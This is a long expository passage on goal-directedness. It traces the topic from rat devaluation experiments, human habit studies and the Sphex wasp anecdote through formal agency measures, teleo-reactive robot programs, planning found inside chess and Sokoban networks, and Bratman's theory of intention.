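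In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less in extinction. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so these rats had not simply had a worse experience. They had evidently learned which food the lever produced, which is hard to reconcile with Thorndike's view that a reward strengthens a response without becoming part of what the animal learns.

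In a 1982 follow-up, Adams found that the result depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once they disliked the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 also came to dislike them, but kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked them. The overtrained rats resemble a person who follows a list of responses she once worked out for herself, but no longer checks whether it serves her.

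*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual explanation, in which two brain systems compete to control behaviour. The goal-directed system dominates at first. Each repetition strengthens a link in the habit system between the surroundings and the response, until the sight of the box is enough to trigger pressing. Studies of rodents with brain lesions support the idea that the two systems are separable.

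### From pressing to belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that these tests can show when it is justified to explain an animal's act in terms of mental states. They restated and defended the argument in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). It requires experimental evidence that the act comes from a belief that pressing causes access to food, combined rationally with a desire for food. The contingency test checks the belief, and the devaluation test checks the desire.

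The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation. A rat that keeps pressing may have no relevant desire, or the experimenter may have failed to change the desire. Heyes and Dickinson agree. In their example, making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how they press for sugar water, but only if they have already had the chance to consume sugar water and pellets while thirsty. A researcher who tested rats without that experience could see no change and wrongly conclude that they were not pressing for the sake of the sugar water.

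The two sides disagreed more sharply about omission schedules, in which an act cancels food that would otherwise arrive. Many animals persist in the act anyway. Allen and Bekoff suggested that such an animal may hold a false belief, which survives because food still arrives often enough. In one experiment, chicks that kept approaching a food bowl got food about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the case of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. When each peck began to cancel the food, the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died out. With no pecks to cancel it, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief. Instead, the pigeon started pecking again, so a false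 belief is a poor explanation.

It is less clear what an animal shows by passing a devaluation test. *GOALIATH* argues that defining goals in terms of belief and desire adds unnecessary theory. The rats in the 1981 experiment must have stored a connection between the lever and a particular food, but that connection could be much simpler than a human belief. A large enough lookup table, with separate rows for pleasant pellets and disgusting pellets, would also pass the test.

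Heyes and Dickinson offer a partial answer. Evolution can make a reactive animal look rational in its natural surroundings, so they want experimenters to test animals in situations where actions do not have their usual consequences. For example, natural selection can hardly have given rats a specific rule for levers that produce nauseating sugar pellets.

### Why human habits are hard to find

If practice turns a rat's goal-directed acts into habits, it should do the same in people. De Wit and colleagues knew of only one experiment that had shown this. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain patterns on a screen, then let them eat their fill of one snack. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

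Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by extra training, with at least 24 people in each group, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist by pressing a foot pedal. A white rectangle on the left of the screen meant they would get a shock to the left wrist unless they pressed the left pedal within 750 milliseconds, and one on the right gave the same warning for the right wrist. One group had 2 trials with each rectangle and the other had 33.

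The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come there, and showed the signals again. They delivered no shocks to the other wrist either, but the students did not know this. A student acting out of habit should still press the pedal for the disconnected wrist. Extra training did not make the students more likely to press it. It also had no such effect with a loud noise instead of shocks, in a computer task that rewarded responses, or in two attempts to repeat the snack experiment.

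These failures also affect what researchers can learn about illness from the test. A person may keep responding after devaluation because a habit is strong, or because the ability to act on what she knows is weak. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do badly on devaluation tests, and some researchers had attributed this to overactive habits. If extra training does not change people's scores, the test may not be measuring the strength of habits. De Wit and colleagues therefore consider weak goal-directed control the better explanation of the patients' scores.

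Pool and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in several laboratories and also found no effect of the amount of training. They suggested that even brief training had made most participants as habitual as the test could measure, so it could not detect any further increase. *The evaluation of devaluation* proposes instead that the snacks had never fully lost their value. Experimenters cannot make volunteers go on eating, some people are embarrassed to overeat, and others misunderstand the purpose of the task. Someone who would still enjoy another crisp has a good reason to press for one. The researchers ran a preregistered version with money instead of food and again found that the amount of training made no difference. If Pool and colleagues are right, the people who kept pressing had a habit, whereas the other explanation implies that they were still pursuing an aim.

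The contingency test has not solved the problem. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports no sign of habits after three days of training, although response rates had levelled off early. Response times in other experiments suggest that three days is long enough to form a habit, so the researchers attribute this result to the test's lack of sensitivity, though they allow that some people may need more practice.

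Other designs have had more success. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people who trained for longer on a game-like phone app became less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed, so repetition alone cannot explain the results. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude roughly half the participants from one experiment and 30 per cent from another, and had not yet checked whether the task predicts habits in daily life.

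### The wasp that was said to repeat itself forever

The best-known story about a reactive rule in an animal is about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. According to the story, she will do this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a 1963 book about the brain, and Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

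*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported moving the cricket forty times for a single wasp. But he also reported that when he tried the trick on another colony of the same species, the wasps soon began dragging the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. In a third place, the trick worked every time. Fabre believed that instincts were fixed, and he treated the flexible wasps as a minority.

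George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test around 1900 with an American species. Their wasp went in alone four times and took her grasshopper with her on the fifth. On the last day of the experiment she needed seven repetitions. Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from a book that mentions the Peckhams' result immediately after Fabre's, but he left the result out.

In the largest trial Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps in the 1980s, moving each wasp's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve wasps went back inside every time, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

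Going back inside may also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner observed that some wasps use the visit to turn round so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. He also watched a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar slid away six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. In a related species, Gerard Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in artificial nests and found that a wasp adjusts how much food she brings based on a single inspection, with the effect sometimes lasting into the following day.

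Keijzer's correction removes the evidence that these wasps are rigid, but it does not show that they pursue aims. A wasp that drags the cricket in on the fifth attempt may have registered that the inspection achieves nothing, or its urge to inspect may have faded with repetition, as it could under a reactive rule. Counting repetitions cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Would it act differently if its acts had different effects?

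In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned the idea behind the rat experiments into a general definition. Agents are systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

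The main example is a mouse on the middle square of three in a row. It can head left or right, but a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way because of ice. The cheese is on the right with 90 per cent probability and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the chance is 0.3.

Suppose the experimenter reverses the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left. An agent should start heading left once it has had enough trials to learn of the change. The same is true if she alters the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Moving the cheese changes the value of ending up on the right, much as illness changes the value of a pellet. Altering the ice changes where an act leads, as the contingency test does.

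The experimenter has to choose her changes carefully, because even a perfect agent would behave as before after some of them. If she makes both changes at once, heading right is again the better choice, at 0.7. If she only lowers the chance of cheese on the right from 90 to 60 per cent, heading right is still better, by 0.55 to 0.45.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the definition to a thermostat. Suppose it switches a heater on below 20 degrees and off above, and someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. When the room falls to 18 degrees, the thermostat switches the unit on. The room gets colder, so the unit stays on. The thermostat still responds to the temperature, but it doesn't respond to the change in what switching on does, so by itself it is not an agent under the definition.

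Although the thermostat alone is not an agent, the thermostat and its design process together count as one, because the engineers would probably have designed it differently if they had known that the unit would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different strategy. The finished system usually is not, because its strategy no longer changes.

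Kenton and colleagues think that an analysis of goal-directedness should often include the process that created the agent, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Heyes and Dickinson leave that process out when they study animals, because they want to know whether the individual's own psychological processes are rational, and evolution alone may explain why a response is well adapted. Each choice suits a different purpose. An explanation of why thermostats switch heaters on in cold rooms has to mention the engineers, but someone predicting what a particular thermostat will do tonight with a cooling unit attached should ignore them unless they are going to rewire it.

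### Putting a number on it

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise this definition for only sorting systems into agents and non-agents. They propose a measure of degree, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which follows Dennett in judging goals by how well they predict behaviour.

To calculate it, a researcher chooses a possible goal and imagines a range of agents that pursue it with different levels of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, such an agent chooses each act a with a probability proportional to exp(β × U(a)), where U(a) is the act's expected utility and β represents competence. If β is 0, the agent chooses blindly, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best act. The researcher finds the β that best predicts the real system's acts and compares the result with guessing:

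MEG = max over β of E[log p(a)] − log(1/n).

Here p(a) is the probability that the imagined agent gives to the act the system took, E is the average over the system's acts, and n is the number of acts available.

Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction comes from an imagined agent that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to β = log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting each side with equal probability gives log 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two acts, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

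MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents that had to reach a target on a windy grid beside a cliff. The score fell towards 0 as they made more of the moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, because more ways of moving then reached it, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The score stayed high even with the larger target when they instead searched for the goal that best explained the moves. The agents always went to the nearest part of the target, so they appeared to be aiming at that part alone.

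Any table of responses maximises some utility function, so a careless measure of goal-directedness would give every predictable system the highest score. MEG does this if the researcher allows goals about the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only goals about something else, such as the agent's position or the cheese.

Even then, a high score does not distinguish an aim from a reactive rule. A mouse that only follows the rule "go to the side where the cheese is" also scores 0.69. If someone altered the floor so that every step carried the mouse the opposite way, and the mouse kept following its rule, it would never reach the cheese again. It would still score 0.69, because reliable failure is as predictable as reliable success under this measure. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. They also suggest that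 changing a system's circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from those that fit its behaviour only by coincidence, but they leave this to later work.

Researchers have since asked the same question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) first estimates a model's abilities from parts of a task, then compares its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should allow. Most of the models tested did not fully use their abilities. This measure differs from MEG because a weak model would score well if it fully used the abilities it had.

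*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether goal-directedness belongs to the system alone. MEG does depend heavily on what the researcher records. The mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 if she records whether it gets the cheese, and 0 if she records only how far it walks, because the distance is the same in both directions.

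## Can reactive rules add up to the pursuit of an aim?

One can start with a creature that has only reactive rules, add one part at a time, and see what each addition lets it do, rather than testing a finished animal or machine from outside. The philosopher David Papineau does this in *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001), which begins with his thoughts one morning when he needed a haircut. The barber down the road would want to talk about philosophy, so Camden Town was better. The tube would be crowded, but it was a nice day, so he could walk, and he had better put his shoes on now. None of these facts alone would have led him to put on his shoes. Papineau wanted to know how far an animal could get without the ability to combine such facts.

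### A ladder of designs

The simplest creature on Papineau's ladder does one thing, R, all the time. An example would be an animal that constantly pumped water through its body to filter out food. It would survive if the water held food often enough, but it would waste effort whenever the water held none.

The next design follows the rule "if C, do R". A frog has several such rules side by side, each with its own detector. Papineau (2004) points out in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* that the sensory states triggering a frog's snap at a fly never lead to any other behaviour. The frog uses different visual information to avoid obstacles, and different information again to jump away from looming threats. Damage to its visual system can remove one of these abilities and spare the others.

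The third design adds a need to the condition, so the rule becomes "if C and need D, do R". An animal that sees a fruit tree climbs it when hungry and lies in its shade when hot. What the animal does on seeing the tree now depends on what it needs. Papineau takes this as the mark of a belief-like state, one that carries information about the present circumstances and can guide action whichever motive is active.

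*Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* illustrates how small the step is from reactive rules to the pursuit of an aim. In its computer simulation, agents without needs evolved three rules: eat or approach grass when it is in view, try to mate when a neighbour is in view, and rest when nothing is. In agents that also had motivations, low energy suppressed mating and high energy turned it on. These agents had much the same reflexes, but their energy level determined which reflexes operated. They could not predict what eating or mating would lead to.

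If an animal is both hungry and hot under the same tree, two rules now apply at once. The fourth design settles the conflict by acting on the strongest need. This is a kind of choice, but the animal compares its needs, whereas Drescher's choice machine compares the results of its possible acts.

An animal of the fifth design learns, so experience as well as ancestry determines which act goes with which circumstance and need. Papineau points out that needs can guide a learned act only if the animal has registered what the act produces, as the rats with little training had. When a bell rings, such an animal could press a lever for food if it is hungry and pull a chain if it is thirsty.

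Even the frog is well adapted, and the learner can acquire complicated routines. But none of these five levels in Papineau's account includes a mechanism that collects separate facts about what leads to what and uses them to choose an act.

### The apple tree

Papineau, in *Human Minds*, uses a primate with two dispositions to illustrate what is missing. When it is hungry, it shakes apple trees to bring down the fruit. When a predator threatens it, it throws any apples it has to hand. One day a predator appears when there are no apples on the ground, but there is an apple tree nearby.

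A person would see that shaking the tree will produce something to throw. The primate will not shake the tree, because only hunger triggers shaking and the primate is frightened, not hungry. If some of its ancestors had happened to shake trees when predators came, natural selection could have given it a third disposition to do so. Training could do the same within its lifetime. But the third disposition doesn't follow from the first two, and each new combination would have to be selected for or trained separately.

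Papineau nevertheless holds that the primate represents the two facts. In his view, what a state represents depends on its biological purpose. Hunger exists to get the animal fed, and the disposition to shake trees serves that purpose only if shaking brings down fruit, so the disposition represents the fact that it does. One may object that the primate only knows how to do something and has no sentence-like record of the fact. He replies that the disposition must have some physical basis in the animal, and that this basis combines with hunger and the sight of a tree to produce shaking, much as a premise would in reasoning. The primate lacks only a way to use the same information for a different need.

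This uses "represent" loosely, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The primate stands beside the tree with nothing to throw whether it represents that shaking produces apples or merely behaves as though it did.

### How conditioning gets round the problem

Papineau uses Pavlov's dog to refute his own first proposal, that no non-human animal can choose an act as a means to a result in a given circumstance unless it or its ancestors have experienced that act producing that result there. A hungry dog approaches food that it sees. If a bell regularly comes just before the food, the bell begins to activate whatever the sight of food activates, and the dog approaches when it hears the bell alone. It does so even if neither it nor any ancestor has ever gained anything by approaching at the sound of a bell. The dog has in effect combined "bells are followed by food" with "approaching food leads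 to eating", and nearly every animal can learn this way.

The dog only used an old means in a new circumstance, since approaching food had led to eating before. So Papineau tried a narrower claim, that an animal cannot pursue a result by an act that has never, in any circumstance, led to that result for it or its ancestors. Dickinson's work on thirst in rats refutes this claim too. The rats learned while hungry to pull a chain for sugar water. Once they had drunk sugar water while thirsty, they favoured the chain over a lever for dry pellets when thirsty again, even though pulling it had never quenched their thirst.

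Dickinson concluded that rats reason with something like sentences: the chain gives sugar water, sugar water quenches thirst, so pull the chain. Papineau agrees that they draw the inference but thinks two ordinary dispositions are enough to produce it. Animals come to want things that regularly precede a reward, such as passing a landmark on the way to their feeding place. By the end of training, the rats therefore want sugar water for itself and tend to pull the chain whenever they want it. Drinking it while thirsty then causes thirst to trigger this want, which leads them to pull the chain.

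In a footnote, Papineau applies the same idea to the apple tree. Suppose the primate has learned to want apples at hand when it is hungry, and it shakes trees whenever it wants them. If the sight of a predator also makes it want apples at hand, it will shake the tree after all. The two dispositions failed to combine earlier because one began with hunger and the other with fear, but the want for apples now connects them.

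Reactive rules can add up to something new if one of them produces a state that triggers another. This requires far less than a general ability to reason, but it also achieves less. A primate that wants apples whenever it sees a predator will shake the tree even if the predator is a bear that likes apples. Someone who wanted the apples only to drive the bear off, and knew that it liked them, would not shake the tree.

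### Learning by watching

Dickinson's rats had pulled the chain and drunk the sugar water themselves. Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, proposed that animals are further limited to learning about means from first-hand experience, whereas humans can also learn from observation.

Papineau uses a story about monkeys on a research station in Puerto Rico to explain why animals that learn by conditioning find it so hard to use what they observe. He heard the story from Ned Block, who heard it from the biologist Marc Hauser, and he offers it as an illustration, not as evidence. The trainers sometimes put coconuts on the camp fire, which made them burst open so that the monkeys could eat the flesh. The monkeys did not start doing this themselves, because a reward strengthens what an animal was doing before the reward arrived, and these monkeys had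 been sitting and watching. They might learn to expect food when someone else put a coconut on the fire, and so salivate or come closer, but this would not get them to pick up a coconut.

Experiments with Japanese quail also contradicted this hypothesis. In 1998, Akins and Zentall let quail watch another quail either peck at a treadle or step on it. The observers copied the act only if they had seen the other bird get food for it. In 2001, Dorrance and Zentall found that the observers had to be hungry while they watched in order to copy the act. Being hungry only later, when they had access to the treadle, was not enough.

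The second result is odd if the quail store the fact that pecking brings food, since they could use that fact whenever they became hungry. Papineau suggests that a hungry quail gets a faint satisfaction from seeing another quail eat, and that this rewards its tendency to copy. Or hunger may make it pay attention to anything involving food. Cecilia Heyes suggested to him that quail usually see others eating while they are eating too, so the sight becomes rewarding through association. He left the choice between these explanations to be settled by experiment.

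After every version of his hypothesis failed, Papineau ended *Human Minds* without an account of what sets human thinking apart. He did conclude that means-end reasoning probably grew by small additions to older systems that link perceptions, needs and acts, with each addition removing one limit and leaving others. On this view, there is no single point at which an animal starts to have aims. The rats can connect a chain with thirst, but this experiment does not show that they could plan something like the walk to Camden Town.

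### Rules in the right order

An engineer can connect the rules without relying on wants, by arranging them so that following one helps bring about the conditions for another. Nilsson worked out such an arrangement in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994). A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of condition-action rules. The robot continually scans the list from the top and carries out the action beside the first condition that holds. It continues that action only while that condition remains the first true one.

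A robot that has to put a mug on a table could use four rules:

1. If the mug is on the table, do nothing.
2. If the gripper holds the mug and the table is within reach, put the mug on the table.
3. If the gripper holds the mug, drive towards the table.
4. Otherwise, drive to the mug and grip it.

Suppose the mug starts on the floor. Only the fourth rule applies, so the robot fetches the mug. Gripping it makes the third condition true, driving makes the second true, and putting the mug down makes the first true. Nilsson requires that each act normally lead to a condition higher on the list. He calls a program universal if it meets this requirement and some condition on the list always holds. Here, the word "otherwise" ensures that one always does.

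Suppose someone takes the mug out of the gripper halfway across the room and puts it back on the floor. The third condition is no longer true, so the robot drops to the fourth rule and fetches the mug again. If the person puts the mug on the table instead, the first condition becomes true and the robot stops. In both cases, a robot that followed a fixed sequence of gripping, driving and releasing would drive on and open an empty gripper over the table.

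To anyone watching, the robot is persistent and takes advantage of good luck. The first rule describes the wanted state of affairs, but the robot's goal is not in that rule, which only determines when the robot stops. Suppose the engineer changes only the first rule, to "if the mug is on the windowsill, do nothing". The robot still puts the mug on the table. The mug is not on the windowsill, so the fourth rule applies and the robot grips it again. The table is within reach, so the robot puts the mug down, and it keeps lifting and lowering the mug until its battery runs out.

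The order of the rules matters as much as their content. If the engineer swaps the second and third rules, the robot carries the mug to the table but then keeps pushing against the table instead of getting the mug onto it, because "the gripper holds the mug" is still true and now comes first.

The engineer who put the rules in order knew that driving brings the table within reach and that gripping makes driving worthwhile, but the program does not record either fact. Nilsson also described how a planning program could write such a list. It would start from the goal, find an act that would achieve it, make the conditions for that act the next goal, and repeat. A machine would then do the means-end reasoning, but it would still finish before the robot moves.

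Nilsson's programs can also take parameters, which makes the goal easier to change. If the engineer writes "place X" instead of "the table" in the rules, she can send the robot to the windowsill by changing one setting. This works because the same steps suit most flat surfaces. Changing the setting would not help if the mug had to go on a shelf above the robot's reach, because the rules don't include fetching something to stand on.

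### Does anything inside have to stand for the goal?

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that a robot's purpose can be implicit in its layers of behaviour, with no stored description of a goal for a central process to consult. In one of his robots, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third made it look for distant places and try to reach them. An observer might still think the robot was following a central plan.

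*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory that collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something came between the fingers, and its arm drew back once the hand had closed. If a person put a can in its hand, the robot would therefore carry on as if it had found the can itself. It kept no record of being in the middle of a search that would have needed correcting.

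Brooks was right that goal-seeking behaviour does not require an inner description of the goal. Herbert and the robot with the mug show this, as the torpedo did. His examples work because the machine can sense whatever its next act depends on. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that many human activities depend on things the senses cannot reach, such as what another person is about to do. The primate by the apple tree faces a similar problem. It can see the tree and the predator, but it is not yet holding the apple that would connect them.

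Robert Kowalski reads a condition-action rule in a production system as a maintenance goal, a conditional that the agent has to keep true. An achievement goal, in contrast, has to be brought about only once. An example of a maintenance goal is "if a predator is near, there is an apple in my hand". When a predator comes near, the agent acquires the goal of having an apple in its hand. It can use its beliefs to break this goal into smaller ones and then act on them, so it might pick up an apple or shake a tree. It could also keep the conditional true in advance by always carrying an apple or by avoiding places with predators.

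A reactive rule would allow none of this variety, but the variety comes from the agent's beliefs about apples, trees and predators. An agent with the maintenance goal and an agent with the rule behave identically if the second half of the conditional already names an act, such as "I throw the apple", and they have no other relevant beliefs. Calling the rule a goal makes a practical difference only if the agent has beliefs to reason with.

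Sometimes the relevant beliefs belong to the designer. Kowalski's online chapter *The Meaning of Life* imagines a designer whose first version of a wood louse moves about aimlessly. She then gives it two top-level goals, to stay alive as long as possible and to have as many children as possible. A critic could ask what purpose survival serves, and what purpose that serves in turn, but has to stop somewhere. The designer uses her own beliefs about the world and about what the louse's body can do to reduce the two goals to smaller ones. The louse needs none of this reasoning to behave as she intended.

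The same rule can also contribute to different goals in different designs. "Drive to the mug and grip it" is a step towards laying the table in one robot and could be a step towards clearing the floor in another. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau reaches a similar conclusion about biological states simpler than beliefs and desires. He allows that they have content, but only relative to a system, so one state can have different contents when we treat it as part of different systems. On this view, no single rule has the mug robot's goal apart from the whole list and the job the list was written for.

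### What a strategy for many goals reveals

Engineers train a modern system by rewarding it for success instead of writing its rules. Training adjusts millions of numerical settings until the system acts well in the situations it meets. The result is a strategy, and the engineers may not know whether it uses a model of the world.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, proved that if such a system can pursue enough different goals well enough, its strategy must contain a model of its environment. They assume a finite, fully observed Markov decision process with fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. The agent's input includes a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal,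 the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

The method of extracting the model amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a mouse crosses a patch of ice with a fixed but unknown chance of reaching the far side. We give it a goal that it can meet either by touching the left wall and then succeeding in at most r of a hundred attempts to cross, or by touching the right wall and then succeeding in more than r of them. A capable mouse touches the wall that goes with the more likely result. If it goes right whenever r is 69 or less and left whenever r is 70 or more, it is acting as if about 70 attempts in 100 succeed, so we can estimate the chance at about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action gives us the whole model without our watching any crossings.

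If P is the true chance of some transition, Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of one half, the error is at most about 0.105 if an agent with δ = 0.1 can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.053 if it can handle goals of 201 steps. Agents that can follow longer goals must therefore carry more accurate information about what their actions do.

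The exception is an agent that pursues only immediate goals, where n is 1. Richens and colleagues prove that its strategy need not contain any useful information about the chances. The mouse that heads right for the cheese would do so whether its chance of success was 70 or 55 per cent, so we cannot tell from its choice which chance it faces. The theorem concerns agents that can take on many goals, so it also does not cover a table for one fixed goal, such as the table that "advances" towards a larger prize.

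The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a model only in the sense that someone who can question the agent at length can work out the model from its answers. The agent need not use the model to produce those answers, since a lookup table on the scale of Block's could also satisfy the theorem. An agent of realistic size would need something more compact, and a model is an obvious candidate, but researchers have to look inside the agent to find out whether it uses one.

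### Looking for a plan inside a network

Some of the early evidence comes from chess. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on ten million games, with each position scored by a conventional chess program. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people without explicitly examining any continuations. Its training had compressed the results of the other program's search into the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. In positions with a single best line, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose.

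In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a whole plan in a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their boards were eight squares by eight with four boxes. The network, a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three layers and updates them three times before each move. It trained on 250 million moves. "Model-free" means that nobody gave it a model of the game or trained it to predict what its moves would do.

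The researchers guessed that a plan might take the form of a map. For each square, the map would show from which of the four directions the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if either would happen at all. They trained probes, which are simple formulas, to predict this information from the network's activity at that square. The probes did much better than similar ones given only the picture of the board.

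As the network prepared to move, the maps changed the way a plan would. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route ran into a problem, the network replaced it with another. The maps became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's activity directly. On boards with a short route and a long one, they wrote the long route into the network's internal map, and the network generally took it. This is the study's most telling evidence that the map influences the moves. During training, the network also began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the same time as the maps appeared.

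Taufeeque and colleagues had independently found similar results in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (2024), with a network of 1.29 million parameters. Their network sometimes walked in circles before a difficult stretch, which gave it more time to compute. A follow-up the next year, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the mechanism. Certain connections encode how each move changes a position, and the network uses them to extend a route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. These connections are a partial model in the ordinary sense, because the network uses them to compute where moves would lead.

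All these Sokoban results come from networks in which each square of the board has its own patch of units. This structure makes a plan in the form of a map easy for the network to learn and easy for researchers to find. The same probes could miss plans that another network stored differently, so failing to find a map there would be only weak evidence that the network doesn't plan.

Training on situations and acts alone can therefore produce means-end reasoning, at least in a game, but the network reasons with a fixed model of that game. If someone moves a target halfway through a puzzle, the network can work out a new route. The robot with the mug could do this only if its rules already suited the new place. But if someone changes the game so that a pushed box slides two squares, the network's connections will still extend each route by one square, and it will keep planning by the old rules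 until someone retrains it.

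## What does commitment to a policy add to wanting an outcome?

The agent that kept switching a fan on and off never lit its lamp because it made a new plan after every act. It needed something to keep it following a plan it had already made, and a stronger desire for light would not have helped.

Michael Bratman's planning theory describes how intentions do this for people. Philosophers had usually begun with intentional action and explained it by desire and belief. On that approach, a woman raises her arm to hail a taxi because she wants a taxi and believes that raising her arm will get her one, and there is no separate state of intending. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman calls this a "glue theory" and begins instead with intentions about the future, such as his own intention to fly home on Sunday. He argues that such an intention involves a commitment to act, and that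 we can understand this commitment by looking at how the intention affects the person's later thinking.

### A plan for one evening

One of Bratman's examples is a decision to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. Suppose a woman decides this at breakfast, for that evening. Her decision settles which one she will go to, so she stops comparing them, although she may want to hear the pianist as much as ever. Wanting to be at both is reasonable, but if they start at the same time, she can't rationally intend to go to both.

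The decision also gives her new problems to solve. She has to get a ticket, work out how to get from her office to the theatre, and find time to eat. Someone who would merely like to see the play one day doesn't have to solve these problems yet.

Her decision to see the play rules out some ways of spending the evening. If a colleague suggests a drink across town at seven, she doesn't have to work out whether she would enjoy it more than the play, because it conflicts with her plan. A lift into town at half past six fits the plan and solves the problem of how to get there. In Bratman's own example, he has to decide how to reach the airport on Sunday. He is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine. He can still take a taxi or a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. He still consults his desires, but his earlier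 plans determine which options he compares.

Someone committed to seeing a play will normally leave when she sees that it is time to go, or at least try to. A desire to see the play would only count in favour of leaving.

Her plan is partial, since at breakfast she has not chosen between the bus and the lift. This suits her, because she does not yet know when her last meeting will end.

### Two demands that desires do not face

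Bratman holds that plans must meet two demands. The first is that a person's plans must all be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. If she learns that the theatre has burned down, she can't rationally go on intending to see the play there tonight, though she can still wish she could.

The second demand is means-end coherence. She must add at least the steps to her plan that she believes are now necessary. At breakfast she need not have chosen a bus. But if she believes the box office stops selling tickets at noon, by noon she must either get a ticket or give up the plan. Otherwise her plans are incoherent. A person who only wanted to go could let noon pass without a ticket and not be incoherent.

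Bratman gives two reasons to accept these demands rather than leave each decision until we have to act. First, deliberation takes time and attention, which are often scarce at the moment of action. The theatre-goer can spend twenty quiet minutes deciding at breakfast, then follow that decision during a hurried evening. Second, people need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. Because she has already decided to go, her sister can arrange to meet her in the foyer, and she can put off her shopping until tomorrow.

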